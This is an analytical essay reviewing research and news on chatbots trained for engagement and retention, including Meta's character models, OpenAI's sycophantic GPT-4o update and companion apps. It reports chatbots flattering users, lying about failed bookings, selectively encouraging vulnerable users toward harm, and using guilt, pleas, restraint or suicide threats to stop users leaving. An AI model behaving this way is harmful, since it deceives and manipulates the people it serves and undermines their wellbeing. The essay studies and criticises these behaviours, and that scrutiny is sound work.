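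The table is good evidence that a larger increase in session length doesn't always come with a larger increase in retention. Predicting whether people would write back produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Avoiding replies that people disliked hardly lengthened conversations, but it raised retention twice as much. This supports using retention as a sign of quality, since people seem to have returned more for replies they liked than for replies that kept them typing.

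The first label also penalises a reply that solves someone's problem and so ends the conversation. Irvine and colleagues did not report what kinds of reply their reward models favoured, so it is unclear how much this mattered. They also did not measure whether users benefited, for example by feeling less lonely.

Meta's project was much larger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how they improved the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Starting from Meta's own Llama 3.1, they built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. Each version went through roughly the same cycle:

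1. Collect conversations from users and testers, filter them for privacy and safety, and pick a varied sample.
2. Have trained annotators compare two replies to the same message and choose the more engaging one.
3. Train a reward model to predict the annotators' choices, and smaller models to predict what users do, such as whether they send another message within ten minutes.
4. Generate several replies to real users' messages, keep the ones with the highest scores, and train the new version to imitate them.
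5. Train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards single replies and not whole conversations.
6. Give the new version to about 10% of users for a week, and compare them with another 10% who keep the current one.

The main reward model has the same form as the logit model of staying and leaving:

chance that annotators prefer reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

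Nie and colleagues judged each version by two measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in the week in which a user was active, so it is related to retention. Engagement depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged, which is closer to session length but covers the whole week. They don't specify which activity they added up to measure depth.

Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased both measures. The largest gains, from different versions, were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

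Some of this probably came from real improvements. The chatbot went from refusing over 20% of users' harmless requests to refusing under 5%. In chats where testers mildly challenged the characters, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth. People who create a character presumably want it to follow their instructions. Letting characters send pictures on request also raised breadth by 1.7%.

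Other changes are harder to judge. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, which could mean the characters became kinder or flattered people more. The model also got worse at mathematics and coding, though few people use character chatbots for mathematics. By the seventh version, it scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 68% for the ordinary Llama model.

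### What else the reward signals picked up

Nie and colleagues made annotators' preferences the primary reward because data on users' behaviour was too noisy, even after heavy filtering. They tried to predict whether users would continue the conversation, leave a heart, give a thumbs-up, give a thumbs-down, or write feedback. Only the predictions of continuing and of a thumbs-up were reliable enough to use. Nie and colleagues used these two only to help choose which replies the model should imitate, not as rewards in reinforcement learning.

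A chatbot can exploit signs of approval, such as a thumbs-up, in several ways. Users often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so the reward model learned to prefer a long answer to a useful question. Users also tend to leave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when people say thanks and good night, so flattery and farewells scored well, much as hearts had encouraged goodbyes in the experiment by Han and colleagues. Rewarding a sign of approval can therefore make conversations shorter, even though the company wants people to stay.

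The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differed between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict reactions from the type of conversation rather than the quality of the reply. It could also rely too much on how happy the user had seemed before the reply.

The two most specific problems involve the thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues do not report a version trained by reinforcement learning directly on whether users continue the conversation, so their results do not show what one would have learned.

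Optimising for the annotators' preferences could go wrong too. A reward model trained on real users' conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for a typical successful version. A second reward model, trained on testers' conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. With real users, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The chatbot also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimised the chatbot to a point where the first reward model's scores were unreliable, and they now aim to keep a new version's win rate on that model below 65%.

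Version 12's faults showed up in the A/B test because users engaged less with it. If the faults had increased engagement, they would have registered as an improvement in the same test.

Another experiment shows why it is hard to trace a chatbot's habits to its reward. Nie and colleagues removed emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so extra emojis could not earn a higher score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied and exaggerated the style of earlier messages in the conversation. So the engagement reward may not be the cause of a manipulative habit in a chatbot trained for engagement.

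Meta's safeguards include automatic checks on new characters, human review of uncertain or reported ones, and filters that block unsafe messages and replies. A new version also has to pass automated tests and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Nie and colleagues also track reply length, repeated phrases and preachiness. These measures should catch dangerous content and superficial tricks, but Nie and colleagues list no metric for whether users become dependent on a character or spend less time with friends. The annotators don't fill this gap, because they were choosing the more engaging reply rather than the one that would do the user more good.

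### Flattery and manipulation

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is an early laboratory study of how far a chatbot may go to win approval. The researchers trained a small open model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users told a therapy-style chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave it good ratings for agreeing. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, the booking tool failed, and users gave bad ratings if they heard about the error.

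The model had been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost every setting. Within a few rounds of the new training, it was encouraging drug use. When bookings failed, it claimed they had gone through or sometimes tried to talk people out of the trip.

Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. These users' descriptions suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. On standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, it scored the same as the original model. A company that looked only at averages across users could easily miss the harmful behaviour.

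The remedies only partly worked. Mixing in safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead steered people away from making them, which was harder to see.

This study is only indirect evidence about retention. The chatbot was rewarded for approval after one or two exchanges, not for continued use, and all the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues also tried rewarding it over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and the behaviour did not get significantly worse. They argue that the results matter as long as a small fraction of real users would reward harmful replies, which seems likely.

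On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users can favour agreeable replies, but it did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

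Retention played a part in OpenAI's choice of a ChatGPT update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company. Engineers made many candidate versions and ran A/B tests on the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate people. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company launched HH because it had done well with users.

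This is the clearest public case of a return-rate metric helping to select a worse chatbot. People probably did come back more, as the A/B test showed, but it was a mistake to treat that as proof that HH was better for them. The public also disliked HH more than the test results had suggested, since ChatGPT's most vocal users began complaining about the flattery right away.

HH was an extreme case of a longer-running OpenAI practice. ChatGPT showed people two replies and asked which they preferred, millions of times a day, and OpenAI used the answers to train GPT-4o. Early versions that relied heavily on this data did not improve much on internal tests of science and reasoning, according to Wall Street Journal passages quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. But using the feedback significantly increased the number of daily users, according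 to a Wall Street Journal report reposted by Low (2025). One person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump.

So people used GPT-4o much more even though the feedback had barely improved its reasoning. Some may still have gotten something valuable, because a science test doesn't measure whether a chatbot is pleasant to talk to. But we can't tell from the increase in use how much of the appeal was good company and how much was flattery.

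OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, but its commercial incentives remain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### What comes before very long conversations

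Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined what people and chatbots write to each other in cases like these. They obtained logs, many through a support group, from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages. Where the model is known, most of the messages are from conversations with GPT-4o. Some of these people believed they had discovered new laws of physics, and others believed they had woken up a conscious being.

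Moore and colleagues drew up 28 categories of message, such as expressions of romantic interest, and used a language model to label every message in the logs. They then estimated how each category was related to the length of the rest of the conversation. In simplified form, the calculation was:

log(messages remaining) = *a* + *b* × (1 if the message is in the category, otherwise 0) + *c* × (how far through the conversation it comes)

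The number *b* measures how much longer or shorter conversations tend to last after a message of that kind. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. After a message in which the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, the rest was apparently over 50% longer, though the paper's wording is ambiguous. The chatbots made or implied such claims in 21.2% of their messages.

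A reward model trained to predict whether users will write back could learn this pattern and favour replies that express love or claim sentience, even if nobody at the company had thought about romance.

However, the study doesn't show that this happened to GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues studied conversations, not training, and published accounts describe OpenAI training GPT-4o on ratings and preferences, not on whether users sent another message. The chatbots may also have been following their users' lead, since a chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest within the three messages after a user did. A user in love with a chatbot will probably write a lot whatever it replies.

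This matters because training compares different replies to the same message. Suppose that, whatever the chatbot replies, 90% of people in romantic role-play write back, and so do 60% of people who ask about homework. In the logs, loving messages would come before longer conversations, but a more loving reply would not make anyone more likely to continue. A perfect reward model would therefore not score a reply higher for being loving. A poor one might still associate romance with continuing, the shortcut that Nie and colleagues worried about, and give a loving reply a high score even when the user had asked about homework.

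All 19 people in the sample had been harmed, so the logs can't show how often a declaration of love puts an ordinary user off. Very long conversations also strongly affect the figures. In one conversation of 5,067 messages, most messages were followed by thousands more. The labels are imperfect too, since the language model agreed with the majority of human annotators on about 78% of the messages they checked. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they found only correlations and that research on causes is still needed.

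### Whether the chatbots became harder to leave

None of these experiments measured a switching cost. The Chai and Meta results show that companies can get people to talk more and return more often, but a better product would have the same effect. In Chai's test, the gain in retention grew over the month. This could mean that users became attached, but it could also come from better replies making people slightly more likely to return each day, by a constant amount. Suppose 95% of users return from one day to the next without the reward model and 95.5% do with it. The second group would be about 4% larger after a week and 17% larger after 30 days, even if no one became attached. Meta's tests lasted only a week, which is probably too short for much lock-in to build up.

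Flattery is a different problem from lock-in, because a flattered user can close the account and lose only the flattery. In the model of staying and leaving, flattery raises *Q* as the user sees it by making the product seem better than it is, but it doesn't necessarily raise the switching cost *S*.

People's reactions to losing GPT-4o are better evidence of switching costs. When OpenAI replaced it with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some users felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for a time, then announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, which led to more protests. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, but Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. Some people Moore and colleagues studied had tried to make their chatbots portable themselves. One asked for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality,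 then pasted it into one new conversation after another.

Leaving would clearly be painful for these people. But people also grieve when a good friend moves away, so the pain doesn't show that GPT-4o was bad for them. It also doesn't show that training on users' preferences made the attachment stronger. A company would have to test that by comparing how attached people became to versions trained with and without those preferences, and none of these accounts reports such a comparison.

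Chatbots can also make leaving harder by making other people seem less appealing. Moore and colleagues include a category for chatbots' claims to understand or support the user in a way that others don't. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the case of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who talked to ChatGPT about suicide for weeks before he killed himself in April 2025. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. Discouraging users from confiding in family could cut them off from alternatives to the chatbot, but a single case can't show whether an engagement reward produced this behaviour.

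Many people had poor alternatives before they used a chatbot. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support, and followed some of them over time through diaries and further interviews. Most had started with ordinary tasks such as schoolwork and drifted into talking about their problems. Many worried about their privacy or about becoming dependent, but carried on because therapy was too expensive or they didn't want to burden their friends. One said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through, but I don't."

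Vecchione and colleagues argue that chatbot companies have optimised their products for engagement and that features such as constant validation deepen people's reliance on them. That may be true, but interviews with users can't show what a model learned in training. Many of the people interviewed would keep coming back even to a chatbot not optimised for engagement, because their alternatives are poor. One participant, for example, couldn't afford $200 for therapy.

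## What AI companions do when users try to leave

People often say goodbye to a companion chatbot before they close the app, as they would to a friend. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports a search of three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions such as "gtg". Farewells appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in each of the other two sets, which came from Flourish, a wellness app, and a chatbot used in an earlier experiment on loneliness. Longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell, and more than half of very long ones did.

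When a user says goodbye, the company learns that they are about to leave. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas says that a company whose app makes money from engagement will be tempted to use that moment to delay the user.

### How the apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested how six AI companion apps respond when users say goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion before sending a scripted farewell. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, starting a new account or conversation each time, and two of them judged which replies were emotionally manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, had no manipulative replies.

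No human user wrote these messages, which the abstract calls "real farewells", so the audit can't show how often actual users get such replies. The definition of manipulation is also broad enough to include "You're leaving already?", which a polite host might say. Replies that described physically stopping the user made up about 13% of the manipulative ones, or 5% of all replies from the five apps.

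De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the six tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4-based companion called Jessie, sent a farewell, and got either a friendly goodbye or a manipulative reply. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a single farewell and a fictional app's reply, and rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

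| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or friendly goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| The companion needs the user | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Questions that press for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| A hint of something still to come | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
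| Physical restraint, in words | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Carrying on as if nobody had said goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics.

All five tactics kept people longer. The most effective was the hint, in which Jessie wrote that she wanted to say one more thing. The paper's headline result is that this raised the average number of messages by more than 14 times the control group's figure. In absolute terms, people sent three or four more messages and stayed about 80 seconds longer.

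In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but left enjoyment almost unchanged, whether the chat beforehand had lasted 5 minutes or 15, so people didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. In the first experiment, anger also helped explain why people sent more messages, but not why they spent more time, which is consistent with people sending a quick complaint. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that about three quarters of the people had repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, even to a chatbot that had just "grabbed" them.

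These results have two weaknesses. Participants said goodbye because the experiment told them to, so they may not have wanted to leave. The control reply closed the conversation, while most of the others gave people something to answer, so a friendly question without pressure might also have kept some participants talking.

### Longer sessions and shorter relationships

The last column of the table suggests that some tactics lengthen a session but risk losing the user. The plea of need raised people's intention to quit by 24 points and the restraint raised it by 28, while the hint didn't raise it. A company that judged replies by session length would keep all five tactics. If it judged them by retention instead, it might stop using the plea and the restraint, but it would have no reason to stop using the hint.

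Retention as a metric could penalise the cruder tactics, which is a point in its favour, but only if users objected strongly enough to leave. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says people are poor at noticing that the hint is manipulative. His participants did rate it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they were no keener to quit.

Nobody in the study had a relationship with the fictional app, and it is easier to say you would quit an app than to quit it. To learn whether these tactics shorten relationships, a company would have to randomly vary its farewell messages and follow its users for months.

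### Accounts from longer relationships

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. Some used companion apps such as Replika, while others used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok.

Several companions claimed to need the user. One asked a woman every morning whether she really loved it, and didn't accept her answer. When a man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

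Chen and Hiniker also report that companions made their love conditional on what the user put in. The closest example they describe is a companion that blocked a woman after arguments until she won it back. Reconciling took many more messages than she normally sent, so she used up her free allowance and had to pay.

Some companions criticized other people in the user's life. One told a woman that her parents might not understand why a concert mattered to her, and promised to stand by her even if others didn't understand. Another sent notifications while a woman was visiting her boyfriend, asking why she was with him and claiming it "could be better". But when one woman said she wanted to go out and talk to people, her companion agreed that she should and added that it would always be there for her.

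In the most extreme case, a Character.AI companion became insulting and possessive. When the woman using it tried to break up with it, it replied that it would kill itself if she left. She ended the relationship anyway and is now afraid to try another one.

Chen and Hiniker recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and approached some people who had already posted about their AI relationships. Participants chose which excerpts to share. A sample like this can show that a behaviour happens, what it looks like and how users experienced it, but not how common it is or whether it keeps people in relationships. Six of the 16 participants had already left theirs. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to users, but transcripts alone can't show what designers intended.

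Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied a larger and younger group in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, using 3,930 Reddit posts. A language model picked out posts that seemed to come from people aged 13 to 17. It was usually right in a check of 1,000 posts, but nobody verified the posters' ages. The findings cover only what some young people write in public, so they don't show how most teenagers use companions.

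Many of these posts are about depending on the company that runs the companion. One user found that most of their older chats had disappeared. Another kept renewing a subscription because losing access felt unbearable, and a third woke up to find the site down and had a panic attack. Some tried to protect themselves by copying old conversations into a second account. But one user said that although they could recreate the character on another service, it wouldn't feel like the same companion.

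### What each behaviour changes

The investment model helps to sort these behaviours, because they keep people in different ways:

| Behaviour | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Comfort and validation | Raises satisfaction |
| Hinting at something still to come | Makes the next few minutes look more rewarding |
| Running down parents or a boyfriend | Makes alternatives look worse, and may eventually make them worse |
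| Drawing out secrets, or quarrels that take effort to repair | Raises investment |
| A character that users can't recreate elsewhere | Makes existing investment harder to move |
| Pleas of need, restraint and suicide threats | Adds a penalty for leaving |
| Charging for continued access | Lowers satisfaction, though investment may keep people paying |
| Losing a user's old chats | Destroys investment |

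The hint resembles the hard-to-put-down content in the model of impulsive and forward-looking selves. It extends a visit without making the visit more enjoyable, and the user would lose no more by leaving than before. When an app loses a user's chats, the user is clearly worse off but has less to lose by leaving, so this isn't a form of lock-in.

A companion's suicide threat makes leaving more painful, but it also makes staying much less pleasant. It raises retention only if the first effect is stronger, which it wasn't for the woman on Character.AI. Pleas and threats work only on users who care what happens to the companion.

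### Caring for the chatbot

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, draws on attachment theory to suggest why people would care. The theory holds that people are motivated to seek comfort from certain others when distressed. A separate motivation leads them to comfort others who seem distressed. A celebrity or a favourite object can provide comfort but doesn't ask for any. A companion chatbot can do both, so a user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and seems to abandon someone in need. De Freitas calls this caregiving-system capture.

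Karpas compares companions to the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy containing a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. People knew the creature wasn't alive but looked after it anyway. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who worried about how the chatbot would cope without them and had read that deleting the account would erase it. An export button wouldn't help this user leave, because they were afraid of harming the companion, not of losing their data. One of the young Reddit users felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew the chatbot wasn't real.

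De Freitas makes two predictions that he has not tested. First, making users more attached to a companion, for example through personalisation, should make its displays of distress more effective at stopping them from leaving. Second, feeling responsible for a companion should help explain why some users spend less time with people, even after researchers account for how much comfort those users seek from it.

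The farewell experiments give the theory little support so far. Guilt didn't explain why participants stayed, and the plea of need, the tactic that appeals most directly to caregiving, had the smallest effect of the five. However, participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and De Freitas and colleagues had suspected beforehand that guilt might require a closer bond.

### Where the behaviour comes from

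De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether these farewells come from training, from developers' instructions or from something nobody planned. Knox and colleagues list several possible causes of clingy behaviour as hypotheses to test. These include engagement targets, jealous characters in the training data and the wish to make companions believable.

For at least one product, the developer's instructions are a likely source of this behavior. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that in 2025 the website for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, exposed the prompts behind its personas, including a romantic companion named Ani. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* says that xAI's instructions describe Ani as "codependent", and a transcript posted on a blog as *xAI Ani System Prompt* includes an instruction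 to be extremely jealous. If the transcript is accurate, someone at xAI asked for jealousy directly. They may have wanted to raise retention, or they may have thought customers would like a jealous girlfriend.

Some users also ask for possessive or abusive characters. Character.AI has one called "possessive boyfriend", and *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) lists others such as "Toxic Girlfriend" and "Alice the Bully". A user created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a book character with a mental illness. De Freitas and colleagues picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, so some of the manipulative replies they recorded may have come from characters whose creators wanted them clingy. That can't explain all the manipulation, because Replika offers a single companion and still had a manipulation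 rate of 31%.

Chatbots that aren't companions can also use possessive language. In 2023 an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that he didn't love his wife and was in love with the chatbot. Knox and colleagues suggest that such behaviour could come partly from jealousy in the fiction and online arguments that language models learn from.

Training a chatbot on signs that users will continue a conversation could teach it to resist goodbyes, but there is little public evidence that it does. Chai has published research on this kind of training, yet its app had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five that used them. Flourish used none, but any of several differences could explain that. It is a public benefit corporation, focuses on mental health, and sold no premium add-ons at the time.

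Product design also matters. A language model's output can start a quarrel, but the company decides whether messages sent during the quarrel count towards a paid limit and whether the app sends notifications while a user is out with someone else.

A developer could separate most of these causes with an experiment. It would train copies of one model with and without an engagement reward, and with and without role-play data, then test every copy on the same few hundred goodbyes under both a neutral prompt and a possessive one. The reward would be responsible if copies trained with it produced more pleas to stay under the neutral prompt, and the prompt would be responsible if only changing the prompt made a difference. Running the same goodbyes through the finished app would show what the rest of the product adds. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model, but a company that keeps its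 earlier versions could do much of it at little expense. Its A/B test records might also show whether anyone noticed the manipulative farewells and kept them because the metrics improved.

### What users gain

Companions also help many of their users. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 8,207 interactions described on Reddit and found that 73% involved some kind of support. The posts mentioned slightly more benefits than harms (11,245 and 10,852), though people who post about a companion may not be typical users. One of the younger users in Namvarpour and colleagues' study tried out different pronouns in a chat before using them with people. Another practised romantic conversations and then told their crush how they felt.

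Experiments support the claim about loneliness, at least in the short term. De Freitas describes one of his own experiments, in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. The relief returned each day for a week but didn't build up. In another team's study, daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

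In De Freitas's experiment, people felt less lonely mainly because they felt heard. A companion can presumably listen well and still let people leave. Flourish produced no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, which suggests a true rate below about 1.5% under the audit's conditions. A six-week study that De Freitas cites also found that students with access to a wellness companion had better well-being by the end than students without it.

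## Whether competition and longer measurement correct the error

The best defence of retention metrics is that people eventually stop using things that aren't good for them. A chatbot can get a thumbs-up by flattering someone, and a headline can get a click by misleading them, but after a few months most people notice that the advice is poor or the articles are empty, and they switch to a better rival if there is one. Retention also reflects things about a product that the company never thought to measure, and it covers every user, not just the few who leave ratings.

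On this view, retention is a poor measure of value only when a company tracks it for too short a time or when its users have no better alternative.

### What longer experiments found

Google can easily show that putting more ads on a search page brings in more money this week. But people who see a lot of bad ads may learn to ignore ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) call this ads blindness in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. Running the test for longer doesn't measure ads blindness well, because the direct effect of the extra ads also changes with the seasons and with other changes to the system, often by more than the effect of learning.

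Hohnhold and colleagues added a final stage to the experiment. After one group had seen more ads than the other for about three months, Google showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what they had learned. On smartphones, the long-term effect was so strong that Google cut the number of ads by about half over two years, which the researchers say was good for both users and the business.

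Google was measuring clicks on ads, but other companies have seen similar reversals in product use. Facebook sent some users only a few, highly relevant notifications. These users used Facebook less at first, but after a year they were more satisfied and used it more than people who got the usual number, according to a post on the company's blog *Analytics at Meta* (2023).

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes more cases, drawing on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was above the comparison group's.

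These experiments support the defence, because in each one a short test favoured something that drove people away later. Return visits can also reveal a problem that isn't visible in revenue. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) reports an experiment on people searching for apps. Showing more ads raised revenue per user by up to 43%, but fewer people used the search feature on a given day, and their searches led to fewer conversions.

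Reversals seem to be rare, however. Most of the workshop's participants did not see them as a common problem, and thought the published literature overstates them because they make interesting stories. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence either way. They list changes to content quality as an exception, and a chatbot becoming more flattering is probably such a change.

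For most changes, a longer test only confirms the result of the shorter one. This is convenient for companies, since most industry tests last two weeks or less, but it does little to support the claim that longer measurement corrects the error, because retention after two weeks and after two months can agree while both reward lock-in.

### Long conversations with Zo

Brinkman and Grudin (2024), in *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, studied the chat logs of 2,000 users of Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that ran from 2016 to 2019. The 10% of users with the longest conversations had fewer conversations than average, and the 10% with the most conversations had shorter ones. If long conversations put people off, training Zo to prolong them would have lowered retention.

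Brinkman and Grudin caution that this is only a correlation, and some of it may be an artefact of how they counted. A single long conversation could give a one-time user of Zo a very high average, while someone who talked to it 50 times had to keep having long conversations to match that. The logs also started a new session whenever a user was silent for more than 30 minutes, so someone who chatted on and off all day would appear to have had many short conversations.

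The pattern also looks different when users are grouped by why they talked to Zo:

| Reason for using Zo | Exchanges per session | Total sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Games and other built-in skills | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| General conversation | 17.7 | 4.0 |
| Friendship | 22.8 | 12.2 |
| Treating Zo as a girlfriend | 40.4 | 10.2 |

The people who wanted a friend or a girlfriend had long conversations and came back far more often than the others. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* found that Pinterest users returned sooner after longer visits, whatever cutoff it used to separate long visits from short ones. That evidence is also observational. These results don't show that long conversations discourage people from returning.

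### Why a longer test can reward lock-in more

The chatbot Zo remembered almost nothing from one day to the next, so even users who were fond of it had little stored history to lose by leaving. Many of today's assistants remember past conversations, so each month of use can add to what a user would lose. A longer test gives people more time to get annoyed with a product, but the product can also become harder to leave during that time.

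Suppose a company tests two changes to an assistant. One sends extra reminders, which bring people back at first but irritate them more every month. The other stores their work in a format they can't export, which makes the assistant slightly worse but raises the switching cost every month. Here is the share of the original users who would remain, using made-up numbers in the earlier model of staying and leaving:

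| Version | After 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 92.4% | 62.3% | 38.8% |
| Extra reminders | 93.7% | 60.5% | 24.9% |
| No export | 91.7% | 66.0% | 52.4% |

(The combined score for quality, alternatives and switching cost starts at 2.5. Reminders add 0.2 in the first month, and the score then falls by 0.1 a month. Removing export subtracts 0.1 in the first month, and the score then rises by 0.1 a month.)

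A one-month test would favour the reminders. A year-long test would correctly reject them but favour the version with no export, which is worse than the original assistant and much harder to leave.

Google's final stage wouldn't solve this problem. If the company gave everyone the same assistant at the end of the year and those who had used the version with no export came back more often, it would know that a year of use had changed their behaviour. It still wouldn't know whether they had grown to like the assistant or just had a lot of work stored in it. Facebook's notification experiment is better evidence of value, because the users were also more satisfied and getting fewer notifications doesn't make it harder to leave.

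### What competition does when switching is costly

Competition could in principle correct the error that remains after longer measurement. Before joining, people can consider how hard an assistant would be to leave, and companies have to compete for them at that stage.

This is why markets with switching costs often have bargains first and high prices later. In the earlier example of two firms competing for one customer, the low first price fully made up for the high second one. Farrell and Klemperer cite introductory offers and price wars as ways companies compete for customers they expect to lock in. But this competition mostly happens before customers join, while retention is measured afterwards, when the company has more power over them.

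A company often has to charge new and existing customers the same price. If an assistant has 100 users who would all accept a $2 price rise, raising the price would bring in an extra $200. Cutting it by $2 instead would lose $200 from those users but attract 50 new ones. If each new user is worth $10 in profit over the time they stay, the cut gains $300 overall and is the better choice. If each is worth only $6, the cut gains $100 and raising the price is better. Switching costs make existing users more tolerant of high prices, but they also make new users more valuable, because those users will stay longer. Switching costs could therefore raise or lower prices.

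Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, found that switching costs, which most economists had expected to raise prices, may lower them when products differ and customers are only partly locked in. They based their model on data about frequently bought packaged goods, where the switching cost is mostly a reluctance to change brands. Luís Cabral reached a similar conclusion in his comment, *Small Switching Costs Lead to Lower Prices*.

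A study of toll-free telephone numbers suggests the opposite. Until May 1993, an American business had to give up its toll-free number if it changed phone company. Viard (2007), in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, found that prices fell once businesses could keep their numbers, so the switching cost had been keeping prices up. The size of the switching cost may explain the difference. A shopper loses little by trying another brand of margarine, but a business that loses its phone number has to tell all its customers. A new user of an AI assistant is probably more like the margarine buyer, and someone with years of history in one is more like the business.

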